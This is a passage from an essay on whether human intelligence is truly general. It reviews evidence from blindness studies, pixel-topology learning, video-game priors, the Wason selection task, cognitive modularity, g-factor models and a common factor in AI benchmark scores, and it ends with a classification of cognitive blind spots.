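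Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the wider evidence in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*. They accept that a strict claim of reorganisation would need proof of new inputs, new computations and an effect on behaviour. But they doubt that amplification alone can explain why the visual cortex of people born blind responds more strongly to sentences with more complicated grammar, or why its response to mental arithmetic depends on how hard the problem is.

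Much stays the same without sight, however. A brain region that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds to bodies explored by touch in blind people. Makin and Krakauer report that some children born with dense cataracts, which were removed as late as age 12, could take in some visual information immediately. They also experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines like railway tracks make one of two equal bars look longer. Xiao and colleagues describe brain scans in which the connections between visual areas followed the layout of the visual field even in people born without eyes.

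The visual cortex can use signals from other senses and may even help with grammar, but it develops with a built-in spatial layout whether or not it receives signals from the eyes. That layout is the evidence most directly relevant to LeCun's operation, and he is probably right that a person would see badly through a scrambled optic nerve.

### Recovering the order of the pixels

Whether a person could make sense of the scrambled signals is a separate question. In 2007, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues set out to test LeCun and Denker's argument in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*. They asked whether a computer could work out where pixels belong if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same unknown way. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, co-wrote both this paper, which disputed the argument, and a chapter that used it.

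Their method relies on the fact that neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same surface, so they tend to brighten and darken together from one image to the next. For every pair of pixels, the researchers calculated the correlation ρ between the two brightnesses across a set of images and converted it into a distance with the formula D = √(−log |ρ|). A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.3, and a correlation of 0.1 gives about 1.5. The formula is accurate only for pixels that are close together, so an algorithm called Isomap linked each pixel to its four nearest neighbours and measured longer distances along chains of these links. It then arranged all the pixels on a flat sheet to match these distances as closely as possible.

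The researchers tried this on photographs of objects against cluttered backgrounds, reduced to 27 by 27 pixels. With 10 photographs, the typical error in a pixel's position was 9.25 pixel widths, about a third of the picture's width. The error fell to 2.43 with 50 photographs, 1.68 with 100 and 1.13 with 2,000. The method also worked on blues recordings cut into small grids of pitch against time.

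So the order is much easier to learn than LeCun and Denker implied in 1992. They assumed that the learner starts with no preference among the possible orderings, whereas this method puts inputs that vary together side by side. The assumption that such inputs belong together is mild and would suit many kinds of data, and Le Roux and colleagues suggest that it may be a general principle for brains as well as for learning algorithms. They did make the problem easier by setting the number of dimensions to two, though they think the computer could have inferred that from the data. They also accepted answers that were rotated or mirrored.

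A similar method could undo LeCun's scrambling. Someone could record the signals passing through his device while the patient looked around, calculate which fibres vary together, and reprogram the device to put the fibres back in order. This would be a much bigger job than the 2007 experiment, because an image of 27 by 27 pixels has 265,356 pairs of pixels, while a million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, and real nerve fibres differ from one another more than pixels do. But a modern computer could do the arithmetic, and the method doesn't require a small image.

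The repair works by turning the scrambled input back into the kind that the patient's visual cortex can handle. The cortex itself would be no better at handling scrambled input than before, which proves LeCun's point about it. But his operation is an example of a task beyond people only if they have to do it without instruments, and whether a mind should get credit for what it does with tools is a question that goes well beyond vision. The repair also works only if the scrambling has a pattern to find. If the device mixed each signal with fresh random noise at every moment, neither people nor anything else could recover the picture.

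### A video game without familiar cues

Local wiring is an assumption about pictures, but people also have expectations about objects, dangers and goals. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on these expectations. The study used a simple platform game in which the player has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and a pink monster, fetch a key and reach a door. Players received no instructions except to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys. Other versions of the game kept the same structure and shortest route but removed some of the familiar cues. Each version had 120 players, recruited online, and nobody played more than one.

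| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
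| Coloured blocks everywhere hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Players also took about three minutes when the researchers reversed the arrow keys or turned the game so that things fell sideways. Nearly everyone who played the original fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did when the key and door were plain blocks.

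Without any of the visual cues, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep them going, so the true average for this version is probably longer than 20 minutes. Most of the speed with which people learn a new game of this kind therefore comes from expectations they already have.

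The disguises might just have made the screen harder to read. To check, the researchers tested similar disguises of a smaller game on a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error. This one started with no knowledge of the world. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what could be climbed did not significantly change how long the agent took. It took about twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which is built to treat similar-looking things similarly.

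In an even simpler game, expectations made people play worse. Thirty players saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They never searched the empty-looking space where the researchers had hidden other rewards. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These results support Chollet's claim that humans are specialised in the problem of being human. They give less support to LeCun's five-step argument, because the expectations that mattered most were also the least specific. Players did worse when they couldn't pick out objects at all, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key or a ladder. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and start to group similar things at three to five months, well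 before they are good at recognising individual objects. Expectations like these would help in almost any environment that contained lasting objects.

The other reason is that people who lost the cues slowed down but could still learn. In a smaller test game, the computer counted about 50 key presses a second from players, or about 60,000 in 20 minutes. The learning program needed about four million to finish the test game, and the full game was too hard for it. This comparison favours people somewhat, because it leaves out those who gave up and the players still knew how gravity and arrow keys work. The researchers also made a version in which that knowledge didn't help, and they had great trouble finishing it, although they had played the game hundreds of times.

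### A human brain in an octopus's body

In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued that the brain also takes its own body for granted. He imagined a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, and doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He reasoned that the brain has built-in conceptions of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that human intelligence needs these conceptions to begin controlling a body.

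Whether a human brain could learn to use the limbs of an unfamiliar body is a better test than whether it would survive there, since a newborn human left alone in its own body wouldn't last more than a few days either. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky treats this as an open empirical question and uses his coin-flipping predictors to describe two possible answers. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which can never learn anything else. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That predictor also starts at 0.73, but after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate would be down to 0.13 and still falling.

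The same distinction applies to most of the evidence in this part of the dispute. It is fairly easy to show that people start with assumptions, as Dubey and colleagues did very clearly, but much harder to show that people can't overcome those assumptions through learning. The kind of specialisation LeCun describes requires at least some cases where they can't. A visual cortex receiving signals from a scrambled optic nerve is probably one such case. The octopus's body may be another, but nobody has any data on it.

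Yudkowsky's main reply is that this wouldn't matter much. He expects that people sitting at a console would learn to control a strange octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, because they would use their whole intelligence and not just the motor cortex. If that failed, they could train a machine-learning system to move the arms, perhaps with Chollet's own software.

He is probably right, but the console makes the task much easier. Engineers design consoles for people with two hands and forward-facing eyes, so the robot's pilot never has to control eight arms the way an octopus does. Reprogramming the device on the optic nerve would also help, by converting a task that some part of the brain can't do into one that it can. Whether this counts for or against human generality depends on whether the range of tasks consists of problems to solve or ways of solving them.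 People could probably find a way to pick up a crab with eight flexible arms, but if the task is to do so by controlling each arm instinctively, they may well be incapable of it.

### Echolocation and Moravec's paradox

Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something that many animals do and humans "cannot do at a high level". The qualifier "at a high level" is important because some people do echolocate. Makin and Krakauer mention blind people who find their way around obstacles by sound alone, some by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Sighted people can also learn to echolocate with practice.

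People can learn to echolocate well enough for it to be useful, although most never try and human ears and brains evolved for other kinds of listening. They are still much worse at it than bats, which can catch moths in the dark, and nobody expects practice to close that gap. Goldfeder and colleagues use echolocation to support their claim that people are "simply incapable" of adapting at a high level to many tasks outside the range that mattered in evolution. Echolocation shows a limit on how good people can get, but it is a poor example of something they can't learn.

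Goldfeder and colleagues find a more general sign of specialisation in *Moravec's paradox*. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could do well at intelligence tests and board games but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Moravec argued that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and fail to notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, he argued, and feels hard because the brain has so little machinery for it.

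The paradox is good evidence that how hard a task feels is a misleading guide to how complex it is, and that much of the brain's power goes into a few ancient tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that it "clearly illustrates the illusion of our generality". Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. They say he is good only by human standards, since it is not particularly hard to write a program that beats him easily.

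This makes a person's ability to adapt depend on what machines can do. In 1980, the world champion could beat every computer, so he would have counted as having adapted to chess at a high level. Carlsen is by most accounts stronger than that champion was, but he fails the same test because computers can now beat him. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that people were always bad at chess and that computers merely revealed it. That is a reasonable claim about how well people play, but it has much less bearing on how many different games they could learn.

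## One general ability or many special ones

Goldfeder and colleagues think of the human mind as a collection of specialised abilities that evolution shaped. Many psychologists would agree, but others believe that people also have a general ability, which they use for any task that takes thought, such as crosswords or tax returns. This disagreement is about how the mind is built rather than how much it can do, but the evidence still matters for the illusion claim. If every human ability had evolved to solve one particular problem, people would probably struggle with problems unlike the ones their abilities evolved to solve.

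### Fodor's modules

A 1983 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor made *module* the usual word for a special-purpose part of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he gave modules. A module deals with only one subject matter. It works fast and automatically, draws only on its own store of information, and passes fairly simple results to the rest of the mind, but not the steps that produced them. It has its own circuits in the brain, develops on a typical timetable in childhood, and breaks down in typical ways after brain damage. A system can lack some of these features and still count as a module.

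Fodor cared most about a module's inability to use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Experience does have some influence, probably in childhood, since adults in some Kalahari hunter-gatherer groups hardly see the illusion.

Fodor thought that modules handle perception and language, but that people don't use them to decide what to believe, because any piece of knowledge might turn out to be relevant to any question. In the nineteenth century, for example, physicists' estimates of the Sun's age counted against Darwin's theory, which needed more time. A module limited to facts about animals could not have taken those estimates into account. Fodor's view therefore doesn't support the claim that human reasoning consists of specialized modules,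 even though he suspected that some thoughts are beyond any human mind.

### The evolutionary argument for specialists

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, extended the idea of modules to reasoning. They argued that our ancestors repeatedly faced the same problems, such as finding food, shelter and mates. Specialised systems solve such problems faster and more reliably than a general one, so natural selection would have favoured a mind with many of them.

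Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, add that these problems occupied only "miniscule regions of the space of possible problems". LeCun makes much the same point about tasks. Cosmides and colleagues also argue that general methods have too many possibilities to search. Someone who plans ten steps ahead, with ten options at each step, has ten billion plans to compare. A specialized system has built-in assumptions about which plans matter, so it can ignore nearly all of them. Cosmides and colleagues accept that people also have a few general-purpose reasoning tools.

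The weakest premise is that specialists are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well, much as one cook with a shelf of recipes can replace many cooks who each know one dish. Fodor also objected that a mind made only of specialists would need something general to assign each problem to a specialist. The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied that the specialists could have access to a shared workspace and process only the problems that fit them, as an enzyme binds only to certain molecules.

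Later writers weakened the definition of a module, and some count any mechanism with a particular function as one. By that definition, working memory is a module because its function is to hold information for a short time, even though the information can be about anything. A mind could then consist entirely of modules and still have any degree of generality.

### Four cards

The best-known evidence for a specialized reasoning ability comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to check?

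The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 can break the rule. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students to try the puzzle got it right, while 46 per cent chose A and 4, and 33 per cent chose only A.

In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) gave people versions of the puzzle that involved an exchange, where the right answer would reveal cheats. In one, a tribe prizes cassava root as an aphrodisiac and has a rule that any man who eats it must have a tattooed face. The four cards stand for a man eating cassava, a man eating nuts, a man with a tattoo and a man without one. Most people correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Across many such experiments, 65 to 80 per cent of people solve the exchange versions,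 compared with 5 to 30 per cent for rules that only describe something, even something as familiar as breakfast. People do equally well with unfamiliar exchanges, and researchers found the same pattern among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

Cosmides also reversed the rule, as in "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who doesn't eat cassava breaks this rule. But people still checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. That is how to catch a cheat, but it is logically wrong, so the story doesn't simply make people more logical.

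The improvement itself is well established. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and found these rates:

| Kind of rule | Experiments | Chose the correct two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and transport | 44 | 29% |
| About what people may or must do | 80 | 64% |

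These are shares of the four most commonly reported answers, so the true rates are somewhat lower. Psychologists agree much less about why the improvement happens. Ragni and colleagues counted 15 theories of the task and called that number "embarrassing for cognitive science".

### Cheats, permissions and relevance

The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people have a general way of reasoning about permission, which covers cheating, etiquette, safety rules and office procedure. Cosmides and colleagues tested this with three versions of an invented tribal law, which required people to wear a piece of red volcanic rock round one ankle if they were going out at night, staying home at night or taking out the garbage. All three versions are about permission, but only going out is a treat for the students who took part. The students got 80 per cent right in the version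 about going out, 52 per cent in the one about staying home and 44 per cent in the one about garbage.

Another experiment gave about 350 people a single rule, that students assigned to a certain good school must live in its town. Volunteers had processed the students' papers, and participants had to choose cards to check for violations. The researchers varied whether the volunteers had children who could benefit, meant to break the rule, and could easily do so. When all three were true, 64 per cent of participants chose the right cards, compared with 46 per cent when two were true and 26 per cent when one or none was. This is strong evidence against a general skill at reasoning about permissions, because the rule stayed the same and people did well only when someone was likely to be cheating.

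In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) think that people hardly reason about the cards at all. On their account, people understand the story and then choose whichever cards seem relevant, and stories about cheats happen to make the right cards stand out. If so, a story without cheats should work too. In one such story, the prince of an imaginary country boasted that everyone of working age there had a job. This made readers think of unemployed people, who would prove him wrong, and 70 per cent chose the right cards. When he said instead that everyone over 65 was without a job, only 25 per cent did.

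People's accuracy can also change when the wording of a rule stays the same. In another experiment, participants had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed a rule that visitors to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62 per cent answered correctly, compared with 15 per cent when the story explained that the rule no longer applied and asked whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway.

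Cosmides and Tooby could accept these results. With Laurence Fiddick, they had argued that people rely on relevance in most cases, but that a more specialised system takes over whenever one applies. That is possible, but it makes the two theories hard to tell apart with this puzzle. One result from Cosmides and colleagues does seem hard to explain by relevance. Cheating should be most interesting when people manage it despite precautions, but participants did worse in that case than when cheating was easy.

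Sperber and Girotto also believe people have an evolved module for working out what speakers mean. Its scope is very wide, since people can talk about anything they can think of. So even if Sperber and Girotto are right that an evolved module produces the results, it doesn't follow that people can reason well only about a few ancestral problems.

Language models are another reason for caution. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* covers Wason's puzzle and other tasks. These models have no evolutionary history of trade or cheating, so an effect of content on reasoning doesn't by itself prove that an evolved, specialized ability caused it. The models may, however, have learned the effect from human writing.

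### Does catching cheats take general ability?

A specialized mental ability that worked entirely on its own should work equally well in people of high and low general ability. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011), in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content*, gave 70 versions of the puzzle to 112 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge. As usual, the students did better with rules about exchanges and safety precautions than with arbitrary rules, such as "diet soda must be in a purple container". But students who did well with one kind of rule also tended to do well with the others, and those who did well overall tended to have higher general intelligence scores.

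In *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave 117 Belgian students either an exchange puzzle or a descriptive one, followed by a short test of whether they could resist tempting wrong answers. Scores on this test correlated at 0.38 with performance on the descriptive puzzle and at 0.16 with performance on the exchange puzzle, and only the larger correlation was statistically significant. But because each student solved only one puzzle, each correlation is based on only some of the 117 students, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

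Their last experiment is more convincing. Some of the 281 students had to remember a pattern of four dots while they chose their cards. This made them worse at the descriptive puzzle but not at the exchange puzzle, so the exchange puzzle seems to need less of the mental effort used to remember the dots.

These results fit together if people have both specialised and general abilities. A story about cheats may make the right cards easier to find, while general ability still helps with reading the story, keeping track of the cards and avoiding careless mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They compare reasoning to working memory, which has separate systems for words and spatial patterns, as well as systems that serve both.

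### How evolution could produce general abilities

Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald argued in 2005 that general abilities evolved alongside specialised ones because our ancestors also faced new and changing problems for which they had no ready-made solution. Kaufman and colleagues similarly argue that complicated, unpredictable situations can all reward the ability to work out what causes what, even if they have little else in common. Natural selection could favour that ability even if no problem ever came up twice.

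Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, find the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with some general intelligence in other mammals, though they want further tests. They also distinguish modules that develop by themselves from modules that people build through learning. For example, reading is far too recent to have evolved, but fluent readers can't look at a word without reading it, which makes reading as automatic as many of Fodor's modules. An adult's specialised skills are therefore weak evidence that the learning behind them was specialised. Cosmides and colleagues can answer that children already detect cheats at three or four, but even a three-year-old has had some practice with sharing and promises.

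Cosmides and Tooby also distinguished *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a fixed set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which solves problems that evolution didn't prepare anyone for. In their view, humans can improvise because they can combine many specialized mental abilities and use information that is true only at a particular place and time. For example, a hunter may work out that a set of tracks belongs to a limping antelope that passed after last night's rain. This is useful today but would be harmful as a general belief about antelopes, so the mind has to keep track of where and when it applies.

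Goldfeder and colleagues treat specialised parts as a reason to doubt that people can adapt to tasks evolution didn't prepare them for. Cosmides and Tooby, two of the leading advocates of specialised parts, thought a large enough collection of them would help explain how people adapt to such tasks.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik objects to general intelligence because she thinks there are many cognitive capacities that trade off against each other, so no mind can maximize all of them. Her main example is the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Someone who keeps trying new things learns a lot but wastes effort, while someone who sticks with what works gets more done but may miss something better. In a 2014 experiment, she and her colleagues showed children and adults a toy that lit up when certain blocks were on it. Four-year-olds were better than adults at discovering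 that it needed a combination of blocks, because the adults tended to assume that each block worked on its own.

Trade-offs like this give good reason to think that no mind can be the best at everything at once, which nobody in this dispute denies, but they don't show that a mind can't be good at many things. Gopnik's own explanation of the long human childhood is that children explore while adults look after them, then exploit what they learned when they grow up, so one person can have both advantages at different ages.

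People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This can be true even if abilities trade off within each person. A family that spends more on its house has less left for its car, yet families with expensive houses also tend to have expensive cars, because some families have more money. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether people differ in some general mental resource, as families differ in money.

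### Extracting g

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure such tendencies by correlation, which is 1 if the scores on two tests rise together exactly and 0 if they have no such connection. Here is an invented example with four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
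| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Spearman's idea was that the tests have just one thing in common, which he called g. If so, the correlation between any two tests equals the correlation of one with g multiplied by the correlation of the other with g. Write v, a and p for the correlations of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles with g. The table then gives three equations:

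v × a = 0.56, v × p = 0.48, a × p = 0.42

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives v² = 0.64, so v = 0.8. In the same way, a = 0.7, p = 0.6, and memory has a correlation of 0.5 with g. These four numbers reproduce all six correlations in the table. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the numbers that fit best.

The square of each number is the share of that test's variation that g accounts for. The shares here are 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent, an average of 43.5 per cent. Another common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. It gives 57 per cent for the same table because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test.

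*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in test scores in real groups of people. Versions of g from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g is a good predictor of how people do at school and at work. So g is a real and useful measurement, but it doesn't follow that the mind contains a single thing called general intelligence.

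### The same correlations without a single ability

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a pattern like Spearman's can arise without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small elements of equal influence, and strength in one is unrelated to strength in the others. Each test uses a random set of these elements: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic, 36 for puzzles and 25 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share 31.36 elements on average, which gives a correlation of 31.36/√(64 × 49) = 0.56. The other five correlations also match the table, so nobody could tell from these scores whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

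Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow a maths lesson better, and arithmetic may help with reading about money or science. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at a limit of its own plus three-tenths of the other:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂, x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁

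Even if the limits K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the finished abilities have a correlation of 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. A psychologist who tested only adults would find a strong common factor, even though no common ability caused it.

According to the *process overlap theory* of Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016), every test needs several mental processes. Some, such as knowing words or picturing shapes, matter only for certain tests. Others, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, matter for nearly all tests. These general processes act as a bottleneck, because someone who loses track of a question will get it wrong no matter how many words they know. On this theory, g summarises how well the processes work together, as a price index summarises many prices without causing any of them.

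These models remove the single general ability but keep a good deal of generality. In Thomson's model, each element helps with many tests. In van der Maas's, abilities support one another, and in Kovacs and Conway's, people use some processes for almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that modules that share some parts would also produce positive correlations. Even completely separate modules could do so if harmful mutations or poor health in childhood weakened all of them together. So g can't settle whether the mind consists of specialized modules, though it makes it less likely that the quality of each module is independent of the rest.

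### What g can't measure

g summarizes differences between people. If everyone were an identical copy of Marie Curie, their true scores would all be the same and a factor analysis would find no g, although everyone could learn physics. A population of less able people could have a very strong g if they differed a lot.

The same problem affects the tasks that matter most to the illusion claim. If no human can do a task, or every healthy adult does it perfectly, the scores don't vary. They therefore can't correlate with anything, and psychologists have to leave the task out of the tests they use to measure g. They also can't include a task that no human can conceive of. So neither a strong g nor doubts about g can be used as evidence for or against LeCun's claim that people have vast blind spots.

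Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) make a related objection to Burkart and colleagues in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*. They call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and argue that a pattern in test scores can't reveal how the mind works or how it evolved. That argument seems a little too strong, since such a pattern can count against some accounts of the mind even if it fits several others.

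*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. It defines a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is to come up. Measuring this doesn't require believing that a hidden quality called intelligence explains the results. For this dispute, it would also be a better way to measure people, though someone still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

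### A common factor in AI models

Researchers can look for a common factor among AI models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. They preferred to call the factor general achievement, because the benchmarks seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

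Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For the 19 models with scores on five main benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science), the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, and the figure fell to 77 per cent after he adjusted for release date.

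He then analysed models from each period separately, with and without the science benchmark:

| Models released | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| September 2024 onwards | 64% (4 models) | too few models |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise, and some trained their models to reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny, and he couldn't confirm statistically that a second factor had appeared. Scores had also risen towards the maximum on several benchmarks, which leaves less variation for a common factor to explain.

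He also reports signs of trade-offs like those Gopnik describes. After he removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but removing the factor would produce negative correlations anyway. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's adjusted scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally variable benchmarks, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25.

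Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science after he removed the common factor, and school arithmetic still correlated with programming, so the models do seem to have had different strengths. But they weren't becoming narrower in the sense that matters for the illusion claim, because their average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59 to 80 per cent as the common factor's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent.

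## Whether a mind can know its own blind spots

Test scores can't reveal a task that no human can conceive of, so evidence about such tasks has to come from somewhere else. The blind spot in the human eye is an encouraging precedent. The retina has no light-sensitive cells where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Nobody sees a hole there, even with the other eye shut, and people seem not to have known about it until the French physicist Edme Mariotte found it in the 1660s. But it is easy to find by drawing a cross with a dot about eight centimetres to its right, closing the left eye, looking at the cross and moving the paper slowly towards the face. The dot disappears at about 30 centimetres.

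So a mind can fail to notice a gap and still find out about it. LeCun's argument depends on gaps that are harder to detect. Step 1 was that people can judge their own intelligence only on tasks they can conceive of. Step 4 was that their impression of being general is therefore no evidence that they are, and that they are specialised. Whether these steps work depends on the kind of gap he means.

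### Five kinds of blind spot

The simplest kind of blind spot is a signal we cannot sense. Bees see ultraviolet light, and bats hear sounds far above the range of human hearing. People lived among both animals for thousands of years without knowing about these signals, until they had instruments that could detect them.

Another is *a task we can describe but not perform*, such as reading ten thousand random digits once and then reciting them backwards. Everyone understands this task, and anyone who has the digits can check the answer.

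*A theory nobody has thought of yet* is a different kind of blind spot, because people lack the idea itself. All the examples come from the past. Newton's contemporaries had no notion of curved space-time, which Einstein used to explain gravity in 1915. Some of them could probably have learned the theory if someone had taught them the mathematics.

People may also meet *a truth they can state but not understand*. In *Nagel on Conceivability*, the philosopher Terence Rajivan Edward (2009) imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and sees a player resign. The players explain, and show on the board, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows all the concepts in the explanation, such as king and move, but can never follow it. Adults have had a similar experience with chess endings that the computer scientist Lewis Stiller worked out in 1991, in which six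 pieces are on the board and the winner needs more than 200 moves against the best defence. Strong players can replay the solutions, but they can't explain what most of the moves are for.

The last kind is *a truth we could not state*, because we can't form the concepts it requires. Nobody can give a human example, since giving one would mean stating it. We can give examples for other animals, such as the truth that electrons have a negative charge, which presumably no monkey can grasp. The nearest human case may be what a bat experiences when it echolocates. As The New York Review of Books explains in a review of Thomas Nagel's work, people could know everything about the brain mechanisms of a bat's sonar without any idea of what the experience is like. We can refer to that experience without being able to state what it is like, just as anyone can refer to "the name of the tallest person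 in Peru" without knowing the name. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any further truth to know beyond the brain mechanisms.

The counting argument shows that some truths are impossible to state, because almost every yes-or-no function of a million nerve fibres is too long to write down. LeCun made a similar joke on the AI Podcast, that all whole numbers are random except the few that people can write out. But length is the only obstacle, since the functions involve only fibres, firing and yes-or-no answers, which everyone understands.

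People can also use logic to prove that some truths are unknowable without finding out which ones. Presumably no mind will ever know whether Julius Caesar had an odd or an even number of hairs when he died. If the number was even, then the statement "the number was even and no mind will ever know that it was" is true. But no mind could know this statement, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. The same reasoning applies to the matching statement if the number was odd, so one of the two statements is an unknowable truth. The logician Frederic Fitch published the underlying argument in 1963. This limit on knowledge applies to every mind and has nothing to do with human specialisation.

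Of the five kinds, only a truth nobody could state is permanently hidden, as the illusion claim requires. A signal or a theory is hidden only until someone discovers it, and a task that people know they would fail isn't hidden. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "there are many tasks we cannot do that are still high utility and important", and they want AI to do those tasks. To know that a task is important, they must be able to describe it at least roughly, so it can't be inconceivable.

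The lack of examples of permanent human blind spots doesn't count for or against LeCun's claim that they exist, because people couldn't list any whether or not they had them. He needs some other reason to believe in them.

### Hidden structure in heat

LeCun's one specific suggestion is that the heat in a gas may hide a strong structure that humans aren't wired to perceive. He is right that the usual description of a gas leaves out a great deal. The measured entropy of nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure is about 33 bits per molecule, so a complete description of one litre would take about 8 × 10^23 bits. That description would fill about 250 million brains, by LeCun's estimate of what a brain can hold.

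Hidden structure of roughly this kind exists. Suppose someone opens a small bottle of gas inside an empty chamber and the gas spreads out. No ordinary measurement can distinguish it from any other sample of the same gas at the same temperature and pressure. But the Austrian physicist Josef Loschmidt pointed out in 1876 that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. If every molecule reversed its direction at the same moment, they would retrace their paths back into the bottle, so their motion still contains a hidden record of where they came from.

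In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn recovered a hidden order of this sort in the laboratory. Some atomic nuclei behave like tiny spinning magnets. After a pulse of radio waves, they turn in step and give off a signal. But some turn slightly faster than others, so the signal soon fades and the nuclei appear disordered. Hahn found that a second pulse brought the signal back. It effectively put the fast nuclei behind the slow ones, and when the fast ones caught up, all the nuclei briefly lined up again.

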